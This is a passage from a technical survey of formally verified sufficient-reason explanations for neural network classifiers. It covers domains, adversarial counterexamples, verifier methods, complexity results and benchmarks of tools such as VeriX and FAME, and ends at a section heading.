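*VERIX* restricts D by distance instead. A set of features S is a sufficient reason within distance ε if the label stays the same for every input that matches v on S and differs from v by at most ε on every other feature. The paper also allows other measures of distance. The definition builds on a similar one for text, which lets each word outside the reason change only to one of its closest neighbours.

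Stated as a claim about the whole feature space, the explanation applies only to inputs x that match v on S and are close to v on every other feature. The second condition is easy to forget because a picture of the explanation shows only the pixels in S.

Wu and colleagues set ε, the most a pixel's brightness may change, to 5% of the brightness range for handwritten digits and 0.5% for traffic signs. With 256 levels of brightness, a pixel can change by only one level at 0.5%. A second photograph of the same sign would almost certainly differ by more than that in at least one pixel, and the proof would then not apply to it.

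The length of the explanation also depends on ε. At 100%, the ball is the whole feature space, and at zero it contains only v, so no features need to be fixed. For one handwritten "0", setting ε to 1% made every pixel irrelevant, so the explanation was empty. A short explanation may therefore mean only that the ball is small. Wu and colleagues recommend a larger ε in such a case, and draw a map of how many more pixels become irrelevant as ε falls.

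This kind of proof suits questions about small disturbances. Wu and colleagues applied their system to a network that uses images from a camera on an aircraft's wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre of the taxiway. With ε at 5%, the proofs cover modest changes in brightness, which is useful when the weather changes. They do not cover the scenes the safety engineer asked about, which have the same shape in the lane, because those scenes are far outside the ball.

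Much of the recent work on neural networks uses this domain. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prefer it because unlimited changes can make explanations too coarse to be useful. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) also works within a fixed distance of the input. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, define an explanation with respect to the input, the domain around it and the property to prove, which at least makes the restriction explicit.

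### What one adversarial example refutes

A classifier is *locally robust* at v if every input within some distance r of v gets the same label as v. Sufficient reasons and local robustness are connected. Suppose that:

1. Every input within distance r of v satisfies P.
2. All those inputs are in D.
3. P is a sufficient reason for y over D.

Then every input within distance r gets y, so the classifier is locally robust at v.

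For example, in the small network with three inputs, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4 is a sufficient reason for the label c₁. For the input (2, 1, 3), x₁ + x₃ is 5, so it stays at 4 or more if no feature changes by more than 0.5. The network is therefore locally robust at this input for r = 0.5, and we know this without looking at the network again. Under the exact condition for c₁, 6x₁ + 5x₃ ≥ 4x₂, it is robust up to about r = 1.5.

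An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the network's label for it changes. In 2014, Szegedy and colleagues showed that an alteration invisible to a person can make a network misclassify an image. If the altered input still satisfies the explanation's condition P, it is a counterexample to the explanation.

Suppose someone explains that a network labelled a photograph "beagle" because the dog has long, drooping ears. An attacker then alters the photograph invisibly, and the network labels it "toaster". The dog still has long, drooping ears, so the ears are not a sufficient reason for the label "beagle" over any domain that includes the altered photograph, such as the whole feature space. Coat colour, head shape and everything else a person can see in the picture are not sufficient either, even all together, because the alteration leaves them unchanged.

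The explainer could reply that P was a precise pattern of pixel values, which the attacker disturbed. That may be right, but then "long, drooping ears" was a loose name for something that people cannot see. The explainer could also restrict D to photographs that nobody has tampered with. That restriction is reasonable for sorting holiday pictures, but it makes the explanation useless for a security camera. Alternatively, the ears may have been only part of the reason, in which case the explanation never implied "whenever P".

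One adversarial example does not show that the ears are irrelevant to the label or that the rule often fails. Local robustness, in turn, does not prove that the ears guarantee the label, because a network could label every photograph within distance r of this one "beagle" and still label a different dog with the same ears "basset hound".

Training can make networks more robust, but according to Boumazouza and colleagues, even networks trained this way may be provably safe only against changes to a few pixels on complex tasks such as classifying ImageNet photographs. For such networks, we should expect that a property visible to people will not be a sufficient reason over the whole feature space.

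### How reasons and adversarial examples determine each other

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva proved a more exact connection in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2019). They define an explanation of a label as a minimal set of feature values that guarantees that label, without tying the set to one input. Its opposite is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees some other label. They call this a counterexample, but "counter-rule" is a clearer name here because the set usually covers many inputs.

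They prove that every explanation of a label contradicts every counter-rule to that label, meaning the two require different values of at least one feature. Otherwise, some input could satisfy both, and the classifier would have to both assign it the label and not assign it. This argument requires that input to be in D. It always is when D is the whole feature space, but background rules may exclude it.

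They illustrate the theorem with a textbook example, a program that decides whether a customer should wait for a table. It has two explanations for "wait":

- There are some customers inside, and the estimated wait is not over 60 minutes.
- It is the weekend, the restaurant is not expensive, and the estimated wait is not over 60 minutes.

It has three counter-rules:

- The estimated wait is over 60 minutes.
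- It is not the weekend, and the number of customers is not "some" (the place is either empty or full).
- The restaurant is expensive, and the number of customers is not "some".

Each explanation contradicts each counter-rule. We can compute the counter-rules from the explanations by choosing conditions to reverse until every explanation is broken. Reversing the condition on the wait breaks both explanations, which gives one counter-rule. The other two reverse the condition on the number of customers, which breaks the first explanation, and the condition on either the weekend or the price, which breaks the second. The same method turns the three counter-rules back into the two explanations. This method extends the hitting-set relation between sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations from a single input to the whole classifier.

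To find the adversarial example closest to v, one picks the counter-rule that requires the fewest or smallest changes to v and makes only those changes. For someone at an expensive restaurant on a weekday, with some customers inside and a short wait, one change is enough, either to a wait of over an hour or to a restaurant that is empty or full.

Ignatiev and colleagues also tried this on a neural network that distinguishes handwritten fives from sixes. To keep the number of explanations manageable, they made every pixel black or white and let only a patch of 20 pixels change in a picture of a five. D was therefore the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 versions of that picture. They found 20 explanations of one pixel each. If any of the 20 pixels is black, the network outputs "5". The only counter-rule is that all 20 pixels are white, in which case the network outputs "6".

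"This pixel is black" is a proven sufficient reason for the answer "5" across a set of more than a million pictures. The same claim about all black-and-white pictures would be absurd. A reader who wasn't told which pictures the proof covers would badly misjudge what the network does.

### Inputs that occur in practice

Most users probably have in mind a different domain, the inputs that the classifier will actually receive. The simplest version is a list of inputs that it has already received. Cooper and Amgoud define reasons whose D is a data set. These are easy to check because a program can run the classifier on each row that satisfies P and compare the labels, which works for any classifier, however large.

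But the guarantee then covers only those rows. In one of their examples, a classifier answers 1 when its first two features are both 1 or its last two are. In a table of six rows, the second feature is 1 whenever the first is, so "the first feature is 1" counts as a sufficient reason for the answer 1. It fails on an input outside the table, a 1 followed by three zeros, for which the classifier answers 0.

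Reasons based on a data set can also contradict each other. Suppose the reason for labelling a mouse "mammal" is that it feeds its young milk, and the reason for labelling an eagle "not a mammal" is that it lays eggs. Both reasons may hold for every animal in the data set, but a platypus from outside it satisfies both and so would get opposite labels.

Covering inputs that nobody has recorded yet requires a description of what a realistic input is. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) use a second classifier for this, an *out-of-distribution detector*, and D is the set of inputs it accepts. It accepts inputs that resemble the ones the first classifier is meant for. Their example is a decision tree that sorts small images into "0" and "1". Without a detector, a set of pixels may fail as a sufficient reason because filling in the other pixels a certain way, perhaps with part of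 a cat, produces an image that gets the other label. The detector is supposed to exclude that image.

Recognizing every possible image of a 0 or a 1 is harder than telling the two apart, so the detector may have to be far more complex than the classifier. Amir and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, explaining a classifier relative to a detector is at least as hard as explaining the detector. A program can quickly find a minimal sufficient reason for a decision tree by itself, but the problem becomes NP-hard when the detector is a neural network, so no known method solves every case quickly.

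Explanations of a neural network's decisions are already hard to compute, but adding a second network as the detector does not move the problem into a harder complexity class. A single larger network can represent the combined condition "if the detector accepts x, then x gets y", and a program that proves properties of networks can be run on that larger network.

The detector can be wrong. Amir and colleagues describe it as an approximation of the intended domain and point out that good detectors are difficult to build. If it accepts a picture of a cat, D is larger than necessary, so the reason may be longer, but the proof still covers every real digit that the detector accepts. If it rejects a real but oddly written 0, the proof does not cover that 0. A cautious designer should therefore prefer a detector that accepts too much over one that rejects too much.

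Recent definitions mostly avoid the problem. The two 2026 papers that let every feature vary over its full range do not try to exclude unrealistic inputs, while *Explaining, Fast and Slow* and *FAME* cover only inputs close to a given one. Boumazouza and colleagues stress that the choice of domain matters, but for a technical reason. Their method calculates bounds on the network's scores, and these can be too loose to prove anything if the domain is badly chosen. The danger is that researchers will choose D to suit the proof rather than the user.

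A detector is more practical than a vague appeal to "realistic inputs" because anyone can run it on the next input. The proof applies if the detector accepts the input, and otherwise the system can withhold the explanation or ask a person to look. A loan officer can use background rules in the same way, by checking that the next applicant breaks none of the rules the explanation needs before repeating the reason.

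## How to prove that a property fixes a network's label

Once P and D are settled, a proof has to rule out every counterexample in D. The usual way is to have a program look for one. A *verifier* takes a network, a condition on its input and a condition on its output. It tries either to find an input that meets both conditions or to prove that there is none. Bassan and Katz (2022), in *Towards Formal XAI*, turn an explanation into such a query:

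- Condition on the input: x is in D and satisfies P.
- Condition on the output: the label of x is not y.

If an input meets both conditions, it is a counterexample and the claim is false. If the verifier proves that no such input exists, the claim is true.

A small network shows how this works. It has three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each a number from 0 to 1, and two ReLU units:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
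- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₃ − 1)
- s = h₁ − 0.5h₂ − 0.15

The label is 1 if the score s is positive and 0 otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 0), h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0 and s is 0.85, so the label is 1. Here are three possible reasons for that label, with D as the whole feature space:

| Possible reason | Result of the query |
|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | Counterexample (1, 0, 0), where s = −0.15 |
| x₂ = 1 | Counterexample (0, 1, 0), where s = −0.15 |
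| x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 | No counterexample, since s is at least 0.35 |

In the last row, h₁ is 1 and h₂ equals x₃. The score is therefore 0.85 − 0.5x₃, which is lowest when x₃ is 1.

Restricting the domain adds constraints to the query. A ball around one input adds tighter limits on each feature, and background knowledge adds its rules. If the network has more than two labels, "not y" means some other label scores at least as high as y, and the verifier can check the other labels one at a time.

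The same query works for a network that makes a series of decisions, such as one that steers a robot. In *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023) join one copy of the network per step into a single network and add constraints on how each step leads to the next. They then ask whether any sequence that matches the reason contains a different action. In their two-step example, one feature guarantees the action and never changes between steps. Its value at the first step therefore explains both actions, whereas explaining the steps separately would list the feature twice.

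### Solving the query exactly

The condition "x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1" covers only a line in the feature space. A wider condition is "x₂ = 1 and x₁ is at least 0.6". To prove that it guarantees label 1, a verifier has to show that no input that satisfies it has s ≤ 0.

Apart from the ReLUs, everything in this query is a linear equation or inequality, and programs solve sets of those quickly. Each ReLU has two cases, and within each case it is linear too. When x₂ is 1, the sum inside h₁ is just x₁, which is at least 0.6, so h₁ equals x₁ and we can ignore its other case. That leaves the two cases of h₂:

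- If x₁ + x₃ is at most 1, h₂ is 0 and s is x₁ − 0.15. Then s ≤ 0 would require x₁ to be at most 0.15, but it is at least 0.6.
- If x₁ + x₃ is more than 1, h₂ is x₁ + x₃ − 1 and s is 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₃ + 0.35. Then s ≤ 0 would require x₃ to be at least x₁ + 0.7, which is at least 1.3, but x₃ is at most 1.

Both cases are impossible, so the condition is a sufficient reason.

An *SMT solver* (satisfiability modulo theories) automates this kind of argument. It handles formulas that combine arithmetic with "and", "or" and "not". It tries one case for each "or", checks whether the resulting inequalities contradict each other, and tries another case if they do. Ignatiev and colleagues used this approach to check Anchor's rules. In their formula, each path through a tree is one case and determines the score the tree contributes.

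*Mixed-integer linear programming*, or MILP, expresses the cases as numbers instead. A MILP solver finds the lowest or highest value of a linear expression under linear constraints, where some variables must be whole numbers. In their 2018 paper on neural networks, Ignatiev and colleagues wrote the network in this form and ran it through both kinds of solver. A common version, which *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* uses, gives each ReLU a variable z that must be 0 or 1. For h₂ the constraints are:

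- h₂ ≥ 0
- h₂ ≥ x₁ + x₃ − 1
- h₂ ≤ z
- h₂ ≤ x₁ + x₃ − 1 + 0.4(1 − z)

If z is 1, the second and fourth constraints force h₂ to equal x₁ + x₃ − 1. If z is 0, the first and third force h₂ to be 0. Under the condition, x₁ + x₃ − 1 ranges from −0.4 to 1. The 0.4 comes from the lower limit, and the third constraint needs no other factor because the upper limit is 1.

The solver can now find the lowest possible s, which is 0.15, at the input (0.6, 1, 1). Because this minimum is positive, the condition guarantees label 1. It also leaves room to widen the condition to any x₁ above 0.3. At (0.3, 1, 1), s is exactly 0 and the label changes.

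The drawback is that the number of cases doubles with every ReLU that could be either on or off. 100 such units give 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, which is more than 10³⁰. A solver rarely has to check them all, because one contradiction can rule out many at once, but this isn't guaranteed.

### Bounding the score

*Bound propagation* avoids the cases by calculating a range for every unit, one layer at a time. The simplest version uses intervals. For "x₂ = 1 and x₁ is at least 0.6", it has three steps:

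1. The inputs have the ranges 0.6 to 1 for x₁, exactly 1 for x₂, and 0 to 1 for x₃.
2. The sum inside h₁ is between 0.6 and 1, so h₁ is too. The sum inside h₂ is between −0.4 and 1, so h₂ is between 0 and 1.
3. The score s is at least 0.6 − 0.5 × 1 − 0.15 = −0.05.

This doesn't prove the claim, because a score of −0.05 would mean label 0. But no input has that score. The calculation combined the lowest value of h₁, which occurs when x₁ is 0.6, with the highest value of h₂, which occurs only when x₁ is 1.

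One remedy is to split the range of x₁ and calculate the intervals separately for each part. If we split at 0.8, the results are:

- For x₁ from 0.6 to 0.8, h₂ is at most 0.8, so s is at least 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.05.
- For x₁ from 0.8 to 1, h₁ is at least 0.8, so s is at least 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.15.

Both numbers are positive, and the two parts cover every input that satisfies the condition, so this is a complete proof.

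A proof needs more parts when the claim is closer to being false. For x₁ from a to b, the interval calculation gives a − 0.5b − 0.15, which is positive only if b is less than twice as far above 0.3 as a is. Proving the claim for x₁ of at least 0.31 therefore takes at least seven parts. The claim is still true for every x₁ above 0.3, but no finite number of parts can prove it this way.

Another remedy is to keep track of how the units depend on the inputs. Between −0.4 and 1, a ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its values at those two points. For h₂, this gives h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₃ − 0.6)/1.4. If we put this expression into the formula for s instead of the number 1, x₁ has the same value throughout, and the lowest possible result is about 0.09. This proves the claim without any splitting. A MILP solver gets the same bound if it temporarily allows z to be a fraction.

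The table compares these methods on two true claims, each with x₂ = 1:

| Method | Lower bound on s if x₁ ≥ 0.6 | Lower bound on s if x₁ ≥ 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.05 | −0.25 |
| Intervals, split at x₁ = 0.8 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Straight line above h₂ | 0.09 | −0.06 |
| Both cases of h₂ (exact) | 0.15 | 0.05 |

### Complete and incomplete verifiers

All four methods are *sound*, which means they never prove a false claim. A verifier is *complete* if it also settles every query correctly, given enough time. Working through every case of every ReLU is complete, because there are finitely many cases and each is linear. Intervals and straight lines are incomplete without splitting. When they fail to prove a claim, there may be a counterexample, or the bounds may be too loose, as they are for three of the methods in the last column of the table.

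An explanation may be correct even if the verifier could not prove it. Only an actual input that fits the explanation but gets the wrong label shows that the explanation is wrong. Anyone can check such an input by running the network on it, however the verifier found it.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* notes that exact solving is possible for ReLU networks, but that researchers often use bounds instead because they are faster. The program in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* combines the two, calculating intervals first and calling a MILP solver only if they are inconclusive. Even then, the intervals help the solver. They can show that a unit has only one possible case, as with h₁ above, which removes a variable z, and they tighten the remaining constraints. If we had used −1 as the lowest value of the sum inside h₂, which is correct for the whole feature space, the straight-line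 bound would have been 0.05 instead of 0.09.

### Shrinking a reason one feature at a time

A verifier can check a reason, but someone has to propose it. The standard method, which Ignatiev and colleagues applied to neural networks in their 2018 paper, starts from the trivial reason "x equals v" and shrinks it:

1. Fix every feature at its value in v.
2. Choose a feature that the program has not tried yet, and ask the verifier whether the other fixed features still guarantee the label without it.
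3. If they do, leave the feature free from now on. If there is a counterexample, keep it fixed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the program has tried every feature once.

For the input (1, 1, 0), freeing x₁ allows the counterexample (0, 1, 0), so x₁ stays fixed. Freeing x₂ allows (1, 0, 0), so x₂ stays fixed. Freeing x₃ allows no counterexample, so the result after three queries is "x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1".

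The result is always sufficient, because the program frees a feature only after proving that the remaining fixed features are sufficient. It is also minimal, even though the program tries each feature only once. Suppose the program kept feature i because it found a counterexample when it tried to free i. That counterexample matches v on all the other features that were fixed at the time. From then on the program only frees more features, so the counterexample also matches v on every feature in the final reason except i. If we dropped i, the counterexample would match the whole reason, so the reason would no longer be sufficient.

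The order in which the program tries the features can change the result. Take the input (0.2, 0, 1), for which s is −0.25 and the label is 0. "x₂ = 0" is sufficient by itself, because h₁ is then always 0 and nothing else can make the score positive. "x₁ = 0.2 and x₃ = 1" is also sufficient, because even with x₂ at 1 the score is only −0.05. Neither of these two values is enough without the other. Both reasons are therefore minimal, and the order decides which one the program finds:

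| Order | First feature | Second feature | Third feature | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | Free x₁ | Keep x₂ | Free x₃ | x₂ = 0 |
| x₂, x₁, x₃ | Free x₂ | Keep x₁ | Keep x₃ | x₁ = 0.2 and x₃ = 1 |

Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) warn in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that the result can depend strongly on this order. Bassan and Katz use a heuristic model to estimate each feature's importance and try to free the least important features first. A bad estimate can make the reason longer, but it can't make it incorrect.

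If the verifier is incomplete, the program has to keep a feature whenever the result is unclear, so the reason may no longer be minimal. For the input (1, 0.5, 1), the label is 0, and "x₂ = 0.5 and x₃ = 1" is enough to guarantee it, since the score is then never above −0.15. But the interval method can only show that the score is at most 0.35, so the program cannot free x₁. It cannot free x₂ or x₃ either, so it returns all three values, which is a correct reason but covers only the input itself.

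An image of 784 pixels needs 784 queries, and Bassan and Katz note that the queries tend to slow down as the program frees more features, because each query then covers more inputs. To reduce this work, they first look for single features that can change the label by themselves. These queries are fast because every other feature is fixed. Such a feature belongs to every sufficient reason, so the program never has to try freeing it. Bassan and Katz also suggest grouping related features into bundles and treating each bundle as one feature, which reduces the number of queries and can make the reason easier to read.

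### Finding the smallest reason

Trying every order would eventually produce the smallest reason, but there are far too many orders. Ignatiev and colleagues instead use the fact that a sufficient reason must share a feature with every contrastive explanation. Their program builds up a collection of sets that any reason has to hit:

1. Start with an empty collection.
2. Find a smallest set of features that shares at least one member with each set in the collection.
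3. Ask the verifier whether fixing these features guarantees the label. If it does, this is a smallest sufficient reason, and the program stops.
4. Otherwise, take the counterexample, add to the collection the set of features on which it differs from v, and return to step 2.

For the input (0.2, 0, 1), the search could go like this:

| Features fixed | Counterexample | Set added to the collection |
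|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1, 0) | x₁, x₂, x₃ |
| x₁ = 0.2 | (0.2, 1, 0) | x₂, x₃ |
| x₃ = 1 | (1, 1, 1) | x₁, x₂ |
| x₂ = 0 | None | |

After the third query, x₂ is the only feature in all three sets, and the fourth query proves that it is sufficient.

Each set in the collection contains a contrastive explanation, so every sufficient reason includes at least one feature from each set. The program always tests a smallest set of features that meets this condition, so no sufficient reason can be smaller than the one it returns.

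The program does not need a full list of contrastive explanations in advance. *Propositional Abduction with Implicit Hitting Sets* (2016) describes the general technique as computing hitting sets on demand. Three sets were enough in the example above, but the program may need a very large number for a large network, and finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard.

As a compromise, Bassan and Katz shrink a reason feature by feature while calculating a lower limit on how small any reason could be. The limit comes from single features and pairs of features that can change the label. Every reason must contain all such single features and at least one member of each pair. If the shrunken reason has seven features and the limit is five, that reason is at most 1.4 times as long as the smallest one. For (0.2, 0, 1), no single feature can change the label, but x₁ and x₂ together can, and so can x₂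 and x₃. Since x₂ belongs to both pairs, the limit is one feature, which proves that "x₂ = 0" is as short as possible.

### How hard these problems are

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time. Deciding whether a reason has a counterexample is in NP, since checking a proposed counterexample takes only one run of the network. A problem is *NP-complete* if it is in NP and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

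Finding a counterexample is NP-complete for ReLU networks, because a ReLU network can represent a logical formula. Suppose every input is 0 or 1, and the formula contains the condition "a or b or not c". The unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if an input breaks this condition and 0 otherwise. Give each condition a unit like this, and let the score be 0.5 minus the sum of their outputs. The network then gives label 1 exactly to the inputs that satisfy the formula. Now take any input with label 0. The empty reason is sufficient for this label only if no input satisfies the formula. A fast way to check reasons would therefore also quickly decide whether a formula has a solution, which is an NP-complete problem.

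Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, classified several such problems for models with yes-or-no features:

| Problem | Decision trees | Networks without hidden layers | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of values a sufficient reason? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
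| Can changing at most k features change the label? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| How many inputs that match these values get label 1? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Checking a reason is coNP-complete rather than NP-complete because a "yes" answer means that no counterexample exists. Σ₂ᵖ covers problems that ask whether something exists that meets a condition in every case. Here, the question is whether a small set of features exists that guarantees the label for every input. *Unifying Formal Explanations* also cites the Σ₂ᵖ result for the smallest reason. #P covers counting problems, which matter when reasons are probabilistic.

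Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can check a reason for a ReLU network's decision or find a smallest one. Finding a smallest reason is probably much harder than checking a reason. Refaeli and colleagues point out that, under standard assumptions, even a polynomial number of calls to a verifier would not be enough to find one in the worst case. Finding a minimal reason takes only one call per feature, which is a good argument for settling for a minimal reason instead of a smallest one.

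Papers in this field sometimes make the stronger claim that these problems need exponential time, which does not follow from P ≠ NP. A common justification was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for formulas with n variables, for some fixed c > 0. (3-SAT asks whether a formula made of conditions like "a or b or not c" has a solution.) OpenAI published a refutation of the hypothesis in October 2026. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm solves 3-SAT and similar problems in less than exponential time, but does not extend to all of NP. Translating another problem into 3-SAT can add so many variables that the advantage disappears.

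The refutation is unlikely to make verifiers faster. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm searches exhaustively on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow wrote in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that P versus NP was still open and that the new algorithm would never beat the method now used on practical SAT problems.

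### When the structure of a model helps

These results describe the worst case, and some networks are much easier to analyse. In a network without hidden layers, the score is a weighted sum, so each feature contributes to it separately. To check a reason, a program can set every free feature to its least favourable value and see whether the label changes. To find a smallest reason, it can calculate how much freeing each feature could lower the winning margin, then free features in order from the smallest loss, stopping when freeing one more could change the label.

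The same idea works for *neural additive models*, in which a separate small network processes each feature and the model adds up the results. Refaeli and colleagues report that the number of verifier calls needed to find a smallest reason grows only in proportion to the number of features. However, such a model cannot represent interactions between features, which can make it less accurate. Refaeli and colleagues also prove that letting features interact, even in small groups of bounded size, makes the problem Σ₂ᵖ-hard again.

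To get around this, they propose a stricter condition, under which a reason must hold even if a free feature takes different values in different parts of the model. In their example, a model adds one term that depends on x₁ and x₂ to another that depends on x₂ and x₃, and only x₂ is free. If x₂ is 0, the terms are −2 and 3, and if it is 1, they are 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so the reason is sufficient. But under the stricter condition x₂ could be 0 in the first term and 1 in the second, for a total of −4, so the reason fails. A reason that passes is always sufficient, and the program can analyse each term separately. But some sufficient reasons fail the test, as they do with intervals, which also let x₁ be 0.6 in one unit and 1 in another.

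Averaging over many inputs can also make the problem easier. *Unifying Formal Explanations* considers sets of features that, when fixed, preserve the label with a certain probability, averaged over the inputs in a data set. Fixing one more feature never lowers this average, although it can lower the probability for a single input. A program can therefore find a minimal set in polynomial time for any model, including a neural network, while the same problem for a single input remains NP-hard. Such a set shows which features the network relies on in general, but it does not guarantee the label of any particular applicant.

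## How large a network these proofs can reach

A program may have to call a verifier a thousand times to find a minimal reason for one photograph, and each call tends to take longer on a larger network. The first neural networks with proved reasons were therefore tiny. Wu and colleagues note that the 2018 image experiments by Ignatiev and colleagues used a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 units to tell two handwritten digits apart.

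Later systems have reached networks with a few million weights, partly through faster methods and partly by proving less. Most of the systems below let each free pixel change by at most a small amount ε, so their proofs cover only near-copies of one picture.

### Testing pixels one by one

VeriX, a system Wu and colleagues presented in 2022, frees one feature at a time in the standard way. It alters each pixel separately to see how much the network's confidence changes, then tries to free the least influential pixels first. The Marabou verifier checks each step.

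The first test of VeriX used a network with two hidden layers of ten units, trained on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. With ε at 5% of the brightness range, VeriX kept 181 of the 784 pixels fixed on average and took about three minutes per picture. It kept 294 when it tried the pixels in random order. The second test used traffic signs from the GTSRB collection and a small convolutional network, which applies the same few weights to every patch of a picture. VeriX kept 357 of 1,024 pixels and took 14 minutes, with ε at only 0.5%.

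Running time grew quickly with network size. At an ε of 3%, increasing each hidden layer from ten units to thirty raised the average time for a digit from 161 to 616 seconds. On a convolutional network, a single traffic sign took 3.6 hours.

Its successor VeriX+, from Wu and colleagues in 2024, makes three changes:

- **Likeliest rival first.** One rival label that can win is enough to show that a pixel must stay fixed, so VeriX+ checks the label with the second-highest score first.
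- **Batches.** VeriX+ tries to free half of the pixels at once and splits the batch only if that fails. If no pixel matters, two checks are enough. If every pixel matters, this takes more checks than going one by one.
- **A better order.** VeriX+ calculates how far the label's score could fall if one pixel changed by up to ε, and first tries to free the pixels with the smallest possible fall.

The table shows what each change added on a convolutional network for traffic signs with about 4,300 weights and an ε of 1%:

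| Method | Pixels kept | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 569 | 1,898 |
| With likeliest rival first | 569 | 1,313 |
| With batches as well | 569 | 394 |
| With the better order as well | 356 | 251 |

The first two changes save time without affecting the reason, because the program still considers the pixels in the same order. Only the new order shortens the reason.

### Proving the claim on a smaller network

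VeriX+ makes fewer calls to the verifier, but each call still has to deal with the whole network. The method in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* makes the calls themselves cheaper by merging units that behave alike. For example, many units may output almost exactly 1 for every picture in the domain. To test whether a pixel can be free, the program works as follows:

1. Merge units until about 10% of them remain, and replace the merged ones with a range that covers every output they could have given.
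2. Calculate a range for each label's score in the small network. This range always contains the score that the original network would give.
3. If the label's lowest possible score is at least as high as every rival's highest, free the pixel. The proof holds for the original network too.
4. Otherwise, take a counterexample from the small network and run the original network on it. If the label changes, keep the pixel fixed.
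5. If the label stays the same, the merging produced a false alarm. Restore another 10% of the units and try again.

The researchers tested this on three networks, and also stopped both methods at a time limit to compare the reasons they had reached by then:

| | Digits | Traffic signs | Photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (approximate) | 400,000 | 600,000 | 4.2 million |
| ε | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
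| Seconds per picture, original network | 208 | 23,504 | 1,838 |
| Seconds per picture, with merging | 122 | 10,235 | 1,181 |
| Time limit in seconds | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Pixels kept at the limit, original network | 409 | 502 | 449 |
| Pixels kept at the limit, with merging | 204 | 231 | 308 |

The third network is the largest in this group of studies, but its proofs guarantee the least. The researchers chose an ε of 0.1% because they found that the network was not very robust. A change of 0.1% is smaller than the step between two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, so apart from the original picture, the proofs cover only pictures with fractional brightness values that the file cannot store.

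The length of a reason is also very sensitive to ε. On the digit network, raising ε from 0.7% to 1.2% increased the average length from 59 pixels to 219.

Anchor took about a second or less per picture on these networks. However, even within these small balls, the researchers counted its reasons as sufficient only 25% of the time for digits, 17% for traffic signs and 3% for photographs.

### Freeing many pixels at once

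Pixels that are harmless to free one at a time may change the label when freed together, so a program cannot test each pixel separately and free all that pass. In the pit viper example, removing either the tail or the venom leaves the label unchanged, but removing both changes it. FAME, the system from Boumazouza and colleagues, avoids this problem by adding up how much each pixel could push the network toward a different label.

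For every rival label, bound propagation gives an upper limit on how far the rival's score could exceed the label's. This limit is a weighted sum of the pixels. At the original picture it is below zero, and the distance to zero is a budget. Each free pixel uses up at most a certain amount of each budget, and the label is safe as long as no budget runs out. The paper's example has two rivals and three features:

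| | Rival 1 (budget 10) | Rival 2 (budget 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 2 | 8 |
| Feature B | 7 | 4 |
| Feature C | 3 | 3 |

FAME finds the largest share of any budget that each feature would use, then picks the feature for which that share is smallest. It picks C first, which uses 30% of the first budget, and then A, which uses 40% of the second. Together they use 5 of the first budget and 11 of the second. Adding B would bring the first total to 12, which is over budget, so B stays fixed. One calculation of the bounds has freed two features here, and it can free hundreds on a picture.

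The bounds are loose if they have to allow for every pixel changing at once. FAME therefore starts by assuming that only a limited number of pixels change, frees a batch no larger than that number, and calculates new bounds. Repeating these steps reduced the average reason from 190 pixels to 122 on a convolutional network that classifies digits. Finally, FAME tests the remaining pixels one at a time, still using bounds.

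On the convolutional traffic-sign network, FAME's reasons averaged 322 pixels and took 7 seconds to compute, while VeriX+'s averaged 338 pixels and took 185 seconds. FAME's reasons can be shorter even though it does not guarantee minimality, because a minimal reason is not always the smallest possible. On the fully connected traffic-sign network, FAME was again much faster, but its reasons were longer (333 pixels against 313).

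The comparison on digits is less clear. On the fully connected network, Boumazouza and colleagues report an average explanation length of 225 pixels for FAME and 280 for VeriX+. But Wu and colleagues reported about 180 for VeriX+ on what appears to be the same network with the same ε. The two teams may have averaged over different pictures, so it is uncertain whether FAME's explanations are shorter there. FAME is much faster on three of the four networks.

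FAME's hardest test was ResNet-2B, a small residual network for CIFAR-10 photographs. In a residual network, some connections skip layers. The exact version of VeriX+ ran out of time or memory on it. With ε set to two brightness levels, a single round of FAME freed fewer than six of the 1,024 pixels. Repeated rounds freed 476 on average and took 32 minutes on a powerful graphics processor. The paper gives a lower figure, 241, for the complete procedure and does not explain the difference. By either figure, more than half of the pixels stayed fixed.

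### Letting the other features take any value

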